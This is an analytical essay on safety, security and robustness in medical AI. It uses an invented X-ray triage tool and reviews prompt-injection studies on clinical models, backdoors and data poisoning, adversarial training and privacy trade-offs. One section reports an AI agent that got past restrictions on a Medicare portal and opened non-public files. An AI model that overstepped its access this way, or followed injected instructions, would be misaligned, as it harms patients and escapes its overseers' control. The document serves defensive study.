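Other methods inspect the finished model, for instance by searching for a small pattern that reliably changes its answers. They generally assume that the trigger always looks the same, but newer triggers may vary. The taxonomy also cites research showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. The make of a scanner and a planted mark can both predict a label, and deciding which of them the model should use requires knowledge of medicine and of where the films came from.

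### Instructions hidden in text and images

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream. If a doctor asks it to summarise a referral letter that contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow that sentence too. Prompt injection means placing text or image content in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. A general-purpose model that describes X-rays in words is open to this attack, but the hypothetical X-ray tool is not, because it follows no instructions and outputs only a score.

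Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models that can read images. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT and ultrasound scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. The models then missed many more of the cancers:

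| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text too small or faint for a person to notice easily worked about as well as legible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the two Claude models.

The study included only patients with a visible cancer, so it could not measure how often an injection would cause a false alarm. It also did not test whether a doctor looking at the same image would have overruled the model. Two of the models missed more than a third of the cancers even without an attack, so a hospital would already have had good reason not to rely on them.

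In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested for errors in both directions. They showed four models 100 short surgical videos and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding. Text that stayed on screen throughout reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high. On 10 clips without bleeding, a false statement that there was bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

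The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a final answer. The attacks made these intermediate assessments less accurate too, so a surgeon who read the model's reasoning might find a consistent but false account of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models may continue to improve, but its performance still fell far too much for use in an operating theatre.

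*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated text conversations between patients and three smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The injected text gave the models a reason to recommend an unsuitable treatment, in some cases by citing invented research. It succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations. Without it, the models made 4 unsafe recommendations in 108 conversations. In 75 of the 108 conversations with injected text, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

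The team then tested the most dangerous scenario on three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. With so few runs, the true rates are uncertain. A model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs in about one of every 20 such tests.

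This second test assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote the patient's message before the model received it. Such code could probably also rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, so it would not need to fool the model. The experiment is better evidence of what models will accept than of a new danger to people with infected browsers. Injection matters more when the attacker controls only a document or image that the model will read, such as a disc of scans from an outside clinic.

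Developers can try to separate instructions from data by marking where a document begins and ends and training the model to follow no instructions inside it. Because this behaviour is learned, it may sometimes fail, whereas a conventional program can keep commands and data in separate channels. Clusmann and colleagues told the models to answer ethically, which reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not significantly help the others. Asking a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer did not work for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, perhaps because the second copy received the same injected text.

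Hospitals can get firmer protection by limiting what the model can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. If a model that summarises referral letters has no access to other patients' records and cannot send messages, a hidden instruction cannot leak those records. It can still spoil the summary, so someone has to compare important summaries with the letters.

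### Easier ways to do harm

All the medical attacks described here were experiments. Someone with access to a hospital's files arguably has easier ways to do harm, which require no knowledge of neural networks. An intruder who wants money can lock the archive, as Qilin did at Synnovis, and one who wants to hurt a particular patient can delete a film or an allergy warning.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping and blurring rather than calculating the best change to each pixel. An intruder in a hospital would probably also choose a simple method, so imperceptible changes to individual films seem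 the least likely of these attacks.

The objection is weaker when the attacker doesn't have to break in. A dishonest clinic that bills an insurer supplies its own images, and if the insurer uses AI to approve claims, the clinic gains by fooling it. Finlayson and colleagues had this kind of motive in mind. For now, the clinic could more easily submit another patient's X-ray. If insurers required signed images tied to a patient, that fraud would become harder and manipulating the scan would become more attractive. Prompt injection takes even less skill, since the attacker only has to write a sentence in a document that somebody will give to a model.

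Attackers can also reach a hospital through its suppliers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on language models that others have trained and shared. A tampered model could therefore spread to many hospitals whose own networks are secure. Poisoned text on the public web could also reach these hospitals.

The best reply to the sceptic is that corrupting the tool can harm far more patients than altering films by hand. If an intruder alters 20 films by hand in the invented hospitals so that the tool misses 20 more patients, the delay harms 2 of them, at the usual rate of one in ten. If a corrupted update instead lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80% in ten such groups of hospitals, each group misses another 100 patients a year, and the delay harms about 100 people across the ten groups. The number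 of flags in each group falls only from about 16.0 to 15.8 a day, so an alarm for days without flags would not go off, and staff would notice only the occasional misses they already expect. Testing the new version on a few thousand labelled films before installing it would reveal such a loss, but it would reveal a backdoor only if one of those films happened to contain the trigger.

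## Whether any one requirement implies another

One requirement implies another only if every system that meets the first also meets the second. An example in which both fail together is not enough to show this, such as a corrupted update that breaches the invented X-ray tool's security and also makes it miss more patients. A single counterexample refutes an implication, and the three requirements give six implications to test.

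### Six counterexamples

*Robustness does not imply safety.* Suppose the tool finds 60% of collapsed lungs on sharp films, blurred films and films from every scanner. Its detection rate doesn't fall when conditions change, but it misses 400 of the 1,000 patients a year and, if delay harms one in ten of those, 40 come to harm. Even if the tool kept its 90% detection rate everywhere, 30 patients a year would still come to harm in a hospital that left unflagged films overnight, so the point holds even for a buyer who considers 60% too low to count as robust.

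*Robustness does not imply security.* Like the hash in a signed image, a checksum is a short code that reveals whether a message has changed, but no secret key protects the checksum. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that checksums catch random noise but not an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. An image archive that relied on checksums would detect damage from a failing disk but not an intruder's changes to a film.

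*Security does not imply safety.* Even if nobody breaks into the invented hospitals' systems, the tool still misses 100 patients a year and harms 10. Lin and colleagues describe a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases.

*Security does not imply robustness.* A model's sensitivity on portable films can fall from 90% to 70% even if no password or signature has been compromised. But if the hospitals accept discs of scans from outside clinics, security does require some robustness, because the model has to withstand images that a sender altered before the hospitals' security controls applied to them.

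*Safety does not imply robustness.* A hospital can safely use a tool that fails on every image from a portable X-ray machine, as long as it never uses the tool on those images.

*Safety does not imply security.* Engineers design many rail systems and power plants to stop when something goes wrong. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, note that this makes it relatively easy for an attacker to shut them down. An attacker who halts a train this way disrupts the service even though the passengers are unhurt.

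None of the six implications survives as a general rule. Even so, there are serious arguments that safety depends on security and on robustness.

### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

This sentence is the subtitle of *Security-Informed Safety* by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), which concerns computer systems that can injure people. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that a system is safe assumes that the system behaves as its makers analysed it.
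2. An attacker can make the system behave differently.
3. So the safety claim depends on security.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The estimate that the invented tool harms 10 patients a year assumes that the hospitals run the same model the maker tested. The safety argument that Bloomfield and colleagues sketch for a device such as an infusion pump includes a claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated. They call this claim tricky to support when software changes even slightly.

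Engineers used to answer premise 2 by saying that the safety system had an "air gap", meaning no connection to the outside world. Bloomfield and colleagues say this gap is often a myth, because safety systems now run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over ordinary networks.

The slogan is stronger than the conclusion, because a tool with a security weakness can still be safe. Bloomfield and colleagues say that considering attacks leaves the hazards the same but may change how likely they are to cause an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 injuries are expected each year and the hospitals have decided to accept up to 12. A weakness in the update channel creates a 1 in 50 chance each year that a corrupted update cuts the tool's sensitivity to 80% for the year, which would harm 10 more patients. The expected total rises to 10.2, so the tool is still safe by the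 hospitals' standard. At a chance of 1 in 4, the expected total would be 12.5 and the tool would no longer be safe.

Attackers improve and old defences weaken, so past years are a poor guide to the 1 in 50, and the maker has to argue for the figure. This supports a weaker version of the slogan, that nobody can justify a claim of safety without examining security. Netkachova and Bloomfield similarly call a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the impact of security.

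If harm means injury or damage to health, safety does not imply security, because a laboratory can leak every patient's records and still provide a safe service. When Qilin published old test results stolen from Synnovis, for example, the publication itself changed no diagnosis.

Whether a leak is a safety failure is better decided by its consequences than by definition. If all loss of privacy counted as harm, every serious leak would be a safety failure, and a hospital would lose a simple way to say that its diagnoses were sound but its records were exposed. A patient whose HIV diagnosis becomes public may stop going to the clinic, which damages their health. A leak can also help someone prepare a later attack, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn about stolen product details. A thief who copied an AI tool's model could search it for the changes to an X-ray that fool it most reliably.

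In their revised safety argument, Bloomfield and colleagues separate the claim about confidentiality from the claim that the device delivers a safe service. They also divide "the system is safe and secure" into issues that concern only safety, only security, or both. Their analysis therefore allows for a leak that leaves safety intact, which contradicts their paper's subtitle. In *Security-informed safety*, Bloomfield, Guerra and colleagues (2017) apply the subtitle's principle to safety-critical systems, where it is much easier to defend.

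### Whether a safe tool needs a robust model

The argument that safety requires robustness can also be set out in steps:

1. A hospital will meet inputs that differ from those the model learned from.
2. A model that is not robust performs badly on some of them.
3. Its errors on those inputs reach patients.
4. So a tool is safe only if its model is robust.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of almost any hospital, but premise 3 depends on how the hospital uses the model. In the earlier example, a quality gate that sent blurred films to a radiologist reduced the misses from 140 to 92 without changing the model.

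A second reader can protect patients from an even worse model. Suppose the tool misses 60% of collapsed lungs on bedside films, and the hospitals pair it with the doctor who glances at every film and misses 15%. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 9% of cases (0.6 × 0.15), slightly fewer than the 10% that the original tool misses alone. Their misses won't be fully independent, because blur can hide the lung's edge from both. But the two together can't miss more than the doctor's 15% if the doctor stays as attentive as before.

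*此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper mainly about Chinese terminology, describes Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's recommendations for high-risk systems in general. They advise designers to put less trust in an AI component that nobody can fully explain, and more in independent layers of defence, monitoring during use, and simpler parts whose behaviour is easier to justify.

The gate and the doctor must also cope with the conditions they meet, so these safeguards move the robustness requirement from the model to the whole arrangement. A gate that measures sharpness lets through a sharp film of a patient lying flat, and a doctor at the end of a night shift may miss more than 15%. The requirement is very hard to avoid at that level, because an arrangement that regularly fails in ordinary hospital conditions, and injures patients when it does, is not safe.

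Safeguards also need protection from attackers. Lin and colleagues make this point about emergency shutdown mechanisms, and it applies to the gate too. An intruder who changed the gate's sharpness limit could let blurred films through to a model that can't read them. A hospital that uses a gate instead of a robust model therefore depends more on security.

### Accident and intent

The usual distinction between safety and security is whether someone intended the harm. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as resilience to "intentional attacks". They divide robustness between the two, putting tolerance of natural changes under safety and resistance to adversarial examples under security.

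The division helps engineers choose defences, as the checksum shows, but it mixes causes with results. Lin and colleagues call the crash of a hijacked car a safety failure, although the hijacker may have intended it. This fits their definition only if "unintended" means unintended by the car's makers. It is simpler to define safety by the injury, whoever or whatever caused it.

An older approach comes from dependability engineering, which studies how systems can deliver a service that people can rely on. Researchers have discussed how safety and security interact since at least 1992, the date of a paper that *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) cites on the subject. Bloomfield and colleagues treat both as kinds of dependability, each concerned with a particular kind of failure. In their account, safety protects the environment from harm by the system, and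 security protects against harm in the other direction. A missed collapse is therefore a safety failure, and a stolen film is a security failure. A corrupted update is both, because an outsider damages the tool and the tool then harms patients.

Some cases are awkward to classify by intent but easier to classify by direction. Suppose a pilot with a collapsed lung edits his X-ray so that a medical examiner, who uses the tool, will let him keep flying. The edit is deliberate, but he doesn't want anyone to be hurt, and he is one of the people in danger. By intent, the edit is a security matter, while the injury he might suffer in the air is a safety matter. Both labels are correct because they apply to different parts of the event. A signature added by the scanner would expose the edit, whatever his motive.

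Suppose a programmer at the maker types the wrong threshold into an update, and sensitivity falls to 80%. Patients suffer the same harm as if a criminal had corrupted the update, and a test on labelled films would catch either problem. A check of the maker's signature would stop a criminal who lacked the key but would accept the programmer's update, because the maker signed it. The staff who first notice the extra misses can't know which has happened and have to switch the tool off either way. Intent matters later, when they decide how to prevent a repeat.

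### An intrusion without a human attacker

The intent test is harder to apply to a case from Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching public medical spending when it got past restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

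Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that "our models took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

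Lin and colleagues' account of security requires an intentional adversary, such as a hacker, criminal organisation, state or malicious insider. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, the event involved no such adversary. It looks like a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definitions, since they list misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what people wanted) among the causes of safety failures. Yet nobody is known to have been hurt, and for the people who run the portal it was a security failure, because the portal failed to control who could open which files.

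A more useful test than intent is whether the source of the trouble can look for a way around a defence. One could save the intent test by saying that the agent itself intended to get in, but a hospital should not have to decide whether a program can have intentions before choosing its defences. Blur does not change when a hospital installs a quality gate, so average error is a reasonable measure against it. A burglar who finds one door locked may try another, and so may an agent that is still trying to finish its task, so a hospital defending against either has to consider the worst case. Intent has worked fairly well as a dividing line because, until recently, nearly everything that searched for a way in was a person or a program carrying out a person's plan.

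The same difficulty arises in law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. It also says that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has ruled on this. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which would presumably depend on a company's precautions, not on whether anyone wanted the files.

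According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government also plans to make AI companies report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". Covering both in one duty makes sense because a company can then report an intrusion before working out which of the two it was.

### What depends on what, and why the names matter

To be safe, any diagnostic tool and its safeguards must together cope with the conditions they will meet, and its maker can't justify calling it safe without examining how an attacker could change or stop its output. Safety's other requirements depend on the tool's design. The model itself must be robust if nothing would catch its errors before they harm patients, and it must resist deliberate manipulation if outsiders can supply its images. Patients' physical safety depends on confidentiality only when a leak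 would help an attacker or affect their care.

Lin and colleagues conclude that neither safety nor security can "compensate for deficiencies in the other". This is right in that better security won't help a tool detect a collapsed lung it would otherwise miss. But a hospital can sometimes limit the harm from both kinds of failure at once. If radiologists read every film within the hour, so that delay harms only 2% of missed patients, a corrupted tool that misses 200 patients a year leads to harm in 4, compared with 10 when a slower hospital uses the intact tool.

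Separate names for the requirements are useful even if one measure can help with several failures. Zhao illustrates the problems that can arise without them with the Chinese word *anquan*, which engineers use for both safety and security. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word associated with guarding people and institutions, for security. He would leave the official titles of laws and standards unchanged.

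In his example, the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could still bypass the signature check on updates and change how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

Zhao is concerned that Chinese engineers have to explain the difference afresh each time, and that forms, checklists and databases fail to record it. He does not suggest that the engineers are unaware of it. He offers reasoning and examples but no count of mistakes, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The same thing could easily happen in English if a hospital's incident form had a single box for "AI failure". Staff would tick it for the blurred film, the careless update and the intruder alike, and anyone reading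 the forms later could not tell whether to buy better scanners, test updates or change the passwords.

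## Where the requirements conflict

Suppose the hospitals want the hypothetical X-ray tool to find as many collapsed lungs as before, resist altered films and reveal nothing about the patients in its training data. Improving one of these may make another worse. Such a conflict is inherent if no design could meet both aims, however much data the maker had. If the conflict comes from a particular technique or from too little data, the maker may be able to remove it.

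### Training against attacks and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, often makes a model less accurate on unaltered ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this loss can be inherent, and proves it for simple artificial data. Imaginary X-rays can illustrate the proof. Suppose the edge of the lung gives the right answer on 95 X-rays in 100. Every X-ray also contains thousands of faint details. Each is barely more informative than a coin toss, but together they give the right answer on more than 99 X-rays in 100. An attacker cannot hide the edge, but can shift all the faint details slightly so that together they indicate the wrong answer.

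A model that is right on 99 films in 100 can be wrong on at most one of the five where the edge is misleading, so it must follow the faint details on at least four of them. When the attacker reverses the faint details on a film with a reliable edge, that film looks like one of those five. The model follows the faint details again and gets at least four in five of these films wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%, a fifth of 95%. A model that used only the edge would score 95% with or without the attack. More data would not help, because on films like these no model can be both 99% accurate and hard to fool.

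Classes of real images may not overlap as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists if images of different classes are far enough apart relative to the changes an attacker can make. Images of collapsed lungs that a radiologist can see probably meet this condition. If the rim of air differs from normal lung by 10% in brightness, an attacker who can change each pixel by only 1% cannot turn an image of a collapsed lung into one of a healthy lung. The proof does not show how to find such a classifier, though, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

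Results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, suggest that much of the loss in ordinary accuracy is avoidable, though some researchers still regard it as unavoidable. *FrameShield* (2025), which concerns unusual events in videos, calls it "intrinsic to robust optimization in general". On CIFAR-10, *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reported that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 47% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 87%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 48% under attacks of the same size and 94% on unaltered images. The networks and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the eight-point loss seems to have come from the technique used in 2019.

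The evidence on medical images is mixed. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* found that adversarial training improved accuracy on chest X-rays under attack by more than 60 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no significant loss in AUC on X-rays. That study used large datasets and modified batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals according to their average and spread across a batch of images. Altered and genuine images have different averages, so the researchers kept separate statistics for each. They think other teams lost accuracy by using one set for both.

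A defence that leaves accuracy unchanged may also give little protection. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* tested a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. Retraining did not change accuracy on unaltered images, but it reduced the pattern's success rate on chest X-rays only from 81.7% to 46.7%. The retrained model classified most of the attacked X-rays as normal, so a queue-sorting tool would not flag them.

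### Privacy and small groups of patients

Differential privacy can reduce accuracy because the noise it adds during training hides rare patterns. Suppose each patient can shift one of the model's internal numbers by at most 1 unit, and the noise is about 30 units. The noise hardly affects a pattern shared by 10,000 patients, which can shift the number by up to 10,000 units, but it hides a pattern shared by only 20, which can shift the number by at most 20.

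The conflict is unavoidable when a pattern appears in only one patient, because the method is designed to stop the model from learning such patterns. For a group of 20 patients, the main problem is too little data. If the maker collected 100 times as many films, the group would have 2,000 patients and its pattern would stand out.

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, trained models on three datasets of very different sizes. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The scores for the first two datasets measure classification, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect. The score for the third measures how well the model's outline of a tumour overlaps with an expert's.

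| Training data | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images | 72% | 69% | 65% |
| 10,000 photographs of skin lesions | 52% | 37% | 16% |
| 131 CT scans of the liver (tumour outline) | 28% | 3% | 1% |

The datasets also differ in task, so size may not explain all of the difference. But the loss is small enough to consider accepting with a million images, while it makes the model useless with 131 scans.

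Ziller and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to use differential privacy with ε set at a billion or more. This reduced performance very little. They then tried to reconstruct training images with one of the strongest known attacks, which always succeeded on models without differential privacy and never on models with it. They conclude that using no differential privacy is negligent. Their advice is sensible because so little performance is lost, but with ε at a billion the mathematical guarantee is meaningless. A better attack might succeed, and they do not claim that the compromise prevents membership inference.

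Later results vary just as widely. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists a chest CT model whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.4% at an ε of 8, and a brain MRI model whose accuracy fell from 88% to 78% at an ε of 5.6.

A loss of overall accuracy does not always fall mainly on minorities. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) found that private training on real clinical data lowered accuracy but largely did not worsen discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses. But men and women are both large groups, so this finding is less reassuring for someone with a rare disease.

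Leaving out privacy protection may also hurt minorities. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* examined the 1% of records most exposed to membership inference in an emergency department dataset. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared in this group more than twice as often as in the full dataset, and Black patients appeared 31% more often.

### Resistance to attack and exposure of training records

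Adversarial training can also make it easier to find out whose records a model learned from. In Song and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, an attacker trying to tell whether an image was in the training data was right 57% of the time with the ordinary model and 76% with the adversarially trained one. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when someone slightly alters a training image, but this stability only partly carries over to new images. Song and colleagues' model withstood attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly and check whether the model stays confident. If it does, the image was probably in the training data.

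Whether adversarial training weakens privacy depends on how closely the model fits its training data, which developers can influence. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proves for simple data that adversarial training can make membership inference either easier or harder, depending on the amount of training data and how much the inputs are altered. It also reports both effects on real images. The conflict is therefore common but not inherent.

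Differential privacy, an obvious remedy, works badly here. In Luo and Li's *DeMem* (2024), adding it cut an adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 39%, and its accuracy under attack from 36% to 24%. Luo and Li instead penalised the model for fitting some images much worse than others, since it tends to memorise these hard images. This lowered accuracy by only about one point. An attacker who wrongly flags one in 1,000 images from outside the training data correctly identified 20% of the training images before the change and 12% after it. On a harder set of photographs, that share fell only from 67% to 65%.

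The 20% could be worse for patients than Song and colleagues' 76%. If an attacker had the records of 1,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data, at these rates the attacker would name 20 people correctly and about one wrongly, so almost everyone named would have been in the data. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) confirm in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* that an attack's measured success depends heavily on the metric and on what the attacker can do.

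Attacks that reconstruct what a model has learned about each class provide a stronger case for an inherent conflict. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied face-recognition models. Several defences against reconstruction worked by making the model rely on faint details that people cannot see, which also made it easier to fool. For each percentage point that leakage fell, accuracy under attack fell by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on the attack's strength. In these models, each class is a person, so reconstructing a class reveals somebody's face. The invented tool's classes are "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung", and a typical image of either would not identify anyone.

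### Locked records in an emergency

A large air sac in the lung, called a bulla, can look like a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and a drain placed in it by mistake can injure the patient. An older X-ray that shows the same sac would warn the doctor. But if the patient is unconscious and nobody on duty has permission to open his earlier records, the restriction that protects his privacy also increases his risk of this injury.

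Many record systems therefore allow emergency override access, known as "breaking the glass". According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the user enters extra login information and a specific reason before the record opens, and compliance staff track every such access. In New York State, the user must be a licensed practitioner or emergency medical technician, or act under a practitioner's immediate direction, and the information must potentially matter to emergency treatment. The patient must be told of the access within ten days, according to HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024). Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a system that ends access when the user logs out and sends a report to the privacy officer.

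The override lets staff open a locked record without prior permission, and a reviewer checks the access afterwards. Suppose staff urgently need a locked record 200 times a year, and the delay in getting permission by telephone harms one patient in 50, or four patients a year (invented figures). An override that takes one minute would avoid nearly all of this harm, and reviewing each use for ten minutes would take about 33 hours of paid staff time a year.

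The later check only helps if someone carries it out. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override in the national record system in 2022. Yet in the OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of respondents said their organisation had not used it. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed the access logs. A national agency also receives an automatic notice of every override, but it cannot easily tell whether a patient at a particular clinic was in danger.

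Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because any override that a doctor can use within a minute is also available to a thief with the doctor's login. Hospitals can limit the damage by letting each override open only one record and raising an alarm when one account uses the override unusually often.

### Stopping as a weakness

An attacker could add noise to every film that is too faint for people to notice but strong enough to make the hypothetical tool's quality gate send them all to a radiologist. A faulty scanner could have the same effect.

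Stopping the tool is safer only while someone has time to take over its work. When every film is marked urgent, none moves ahead of the others, so ten days of this would do as much harm as the ten-day outage described earlier, in which 27 patients wait and 2.7 come to harm. If the noise would have cut the tool's sensitivity to 40% without the gate, the tool would still have moved 11 of the 27 forward, and only 1.6 patients would have come to harm.

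*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that, in its mathematical setting, resistance to attack trades off against ordinary performance regardless of the rule for when the model abstains. A gate that rejects a larger share of suspicious films will also reject more harmless ones. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) is more encouraging. It proves that a decision-maker who abstains optimally never does worse than one who cannot abstain, whatever the penalty for abstaining, because the first could always choose never to abstain. But that paper concerns people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision, not attackers who want the system to stop. A hospital also sets its gate's limit in advance, and a limit that suits normal days may be a bad one during an attack.

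Any system that stops when in doubt has this weakness, because whoever controls the input can create doubt. The harm depends on how the hospitals respond. The gate normally rejects about 14 films a day, so they could set an alarm to go off at 50 and ask a doctor to glance at every film until engineers find the cause. As in the outage, this would cut the harm from 2.7 patients to about 0.4.

### How a maker can choose

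A maker first has to measure how each defence affects the other requirements. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, suggests that most arise because defences change how much a model memorises or overfits its training data. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides software for testing a defence against several risks at once. Its built-in datasets contain no medical images, so the maker would have to add its own.

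Some choices can then be made by counting the patients each option would harm. Suppose adversarial training lowers the invented tool's sensitivity from 90% to 88%, so that 12 patients a year come to harm instead of 10. If an attack altered every film, sensitivity would be 60% with adversarial training and 20% without it. Radiologists using the standard tool would then find about two unflagged collapses a day instead of two a week, and would probably notice within a month. During that month, misses would harm 6.7 patients with the standard tool and 3.3 with the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is therefore worthwhile only if the hospitals expect such an attack more than about once every 21 months. If signed images can block the same attack without lowering sensitivity, the maker should start with those.

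Privacy does not fit into this calculation. Suppose differential privacy with an ε of 1 lowers the tool's sensitivity to 87%, which harms three more patients a year. In return, the attacker in the earlier example of differential privacy could correctly name at most 27 people from the training data, instead of 60. That protects 11 people for each extra injury, but no calculation can determine whether that is a good exchange. The injuries happen every year, while the exposure happens only if someone attacks. The exchange also injures future patients to protect the privacy of past ones.

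The maker can express part of the privacy loss as harm to patients, for example by estimating how many would avoid treatment after a leak. For the rest, it should publish both figures and ask patients what they would accept. It can also look for measures that avoid the choice, such as letting only hospital staff query the tool and showing them a flag without the score. These measures limit what an attacker can learn without reducing sensitivity.

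Whether protecting privacy justifies extra injuries will depend on the tool. Few patients would accept three extra injuries a year to hide that somebody once had a chest X-ray, but many might to hide an HIV diagnosis.

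## Analysing hazards and threats together in one assurance case

The quality gate keeps blurred films away from the invented X-ray tool, but it also lets an attacker swamp the radiologists by adding noise to every film. Neither a safety engineer who studied only blur nor a security engineer who studied only the image archive would notice this. Makers can avoid such gaps by analysing accidents and attacks together. They can then present the results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use.

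### A shared list of harms

Both engineers need to start from the same list of outcomes to prevent. For the invented tool, the list might include a patient with a collapsed lung who waits too long, a healthy patient who gets a chest drain, and a stranger who reads a patient's records. If the list covered only injuries, the engineers would ignore leaks of records in every later step, because a leak may injure nobody.

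In hazard analysis, the safety engineer asks what could go wrong without anyone intending it, such as a patient moving during the exposure, and traces the events to an entry on the shared list of harmful outcomes. In threat modelling, the security engineer asks who might want to interfere, what they could reach and which weakness they would use, then traces the attack to an outcome on the same list. Sharing the list lets both engineers see when one measure, such as reading unflagged films sooner, would limit the harm from some accidents and some attacks.

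For each control, meaning a measure that reduces a risk, the engineers then ask how it affects the other requirements. Their results for five events might look like this (invented):

| Event | Cause | Hazardous situation | Harm | Control | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor portable film | Patient moves and blur hides the edge of the lung | Patient with a collapse waits without a flag | Lung deteriorates before treatment | Quality gate sends the film to urgent human reading | 5,000 extra urgent readings a year, and a way for an attacker to swamp the radiologists |
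| Image altered in transit | Intruder on the hospital network erases the collapse | Tool and radiologist both read a false film | Patient goes untreated | Scanner signs each film, and the tool and screens check the signature | Tool rejects genuine films that have lost their signature |
| Ransomware | Criminals use a stolen password to lock the archive | Films go unread overnight | Delayed treatment, including for other diseases | Second proof of identity at login, isolated backups, a plan for reading films by hand | Slower login in an emergency |
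| Poisoned retraining data | Someone at a supplying hospital adds a mark to films of collapsed lungs and labels them healthy | Tool misses collapses on films with the mark | Lung deteriorates before treatment | Maker checks labels and discards films that look out of place | Maker may discard genuine films of rare patients, so the tool becomes less robust |
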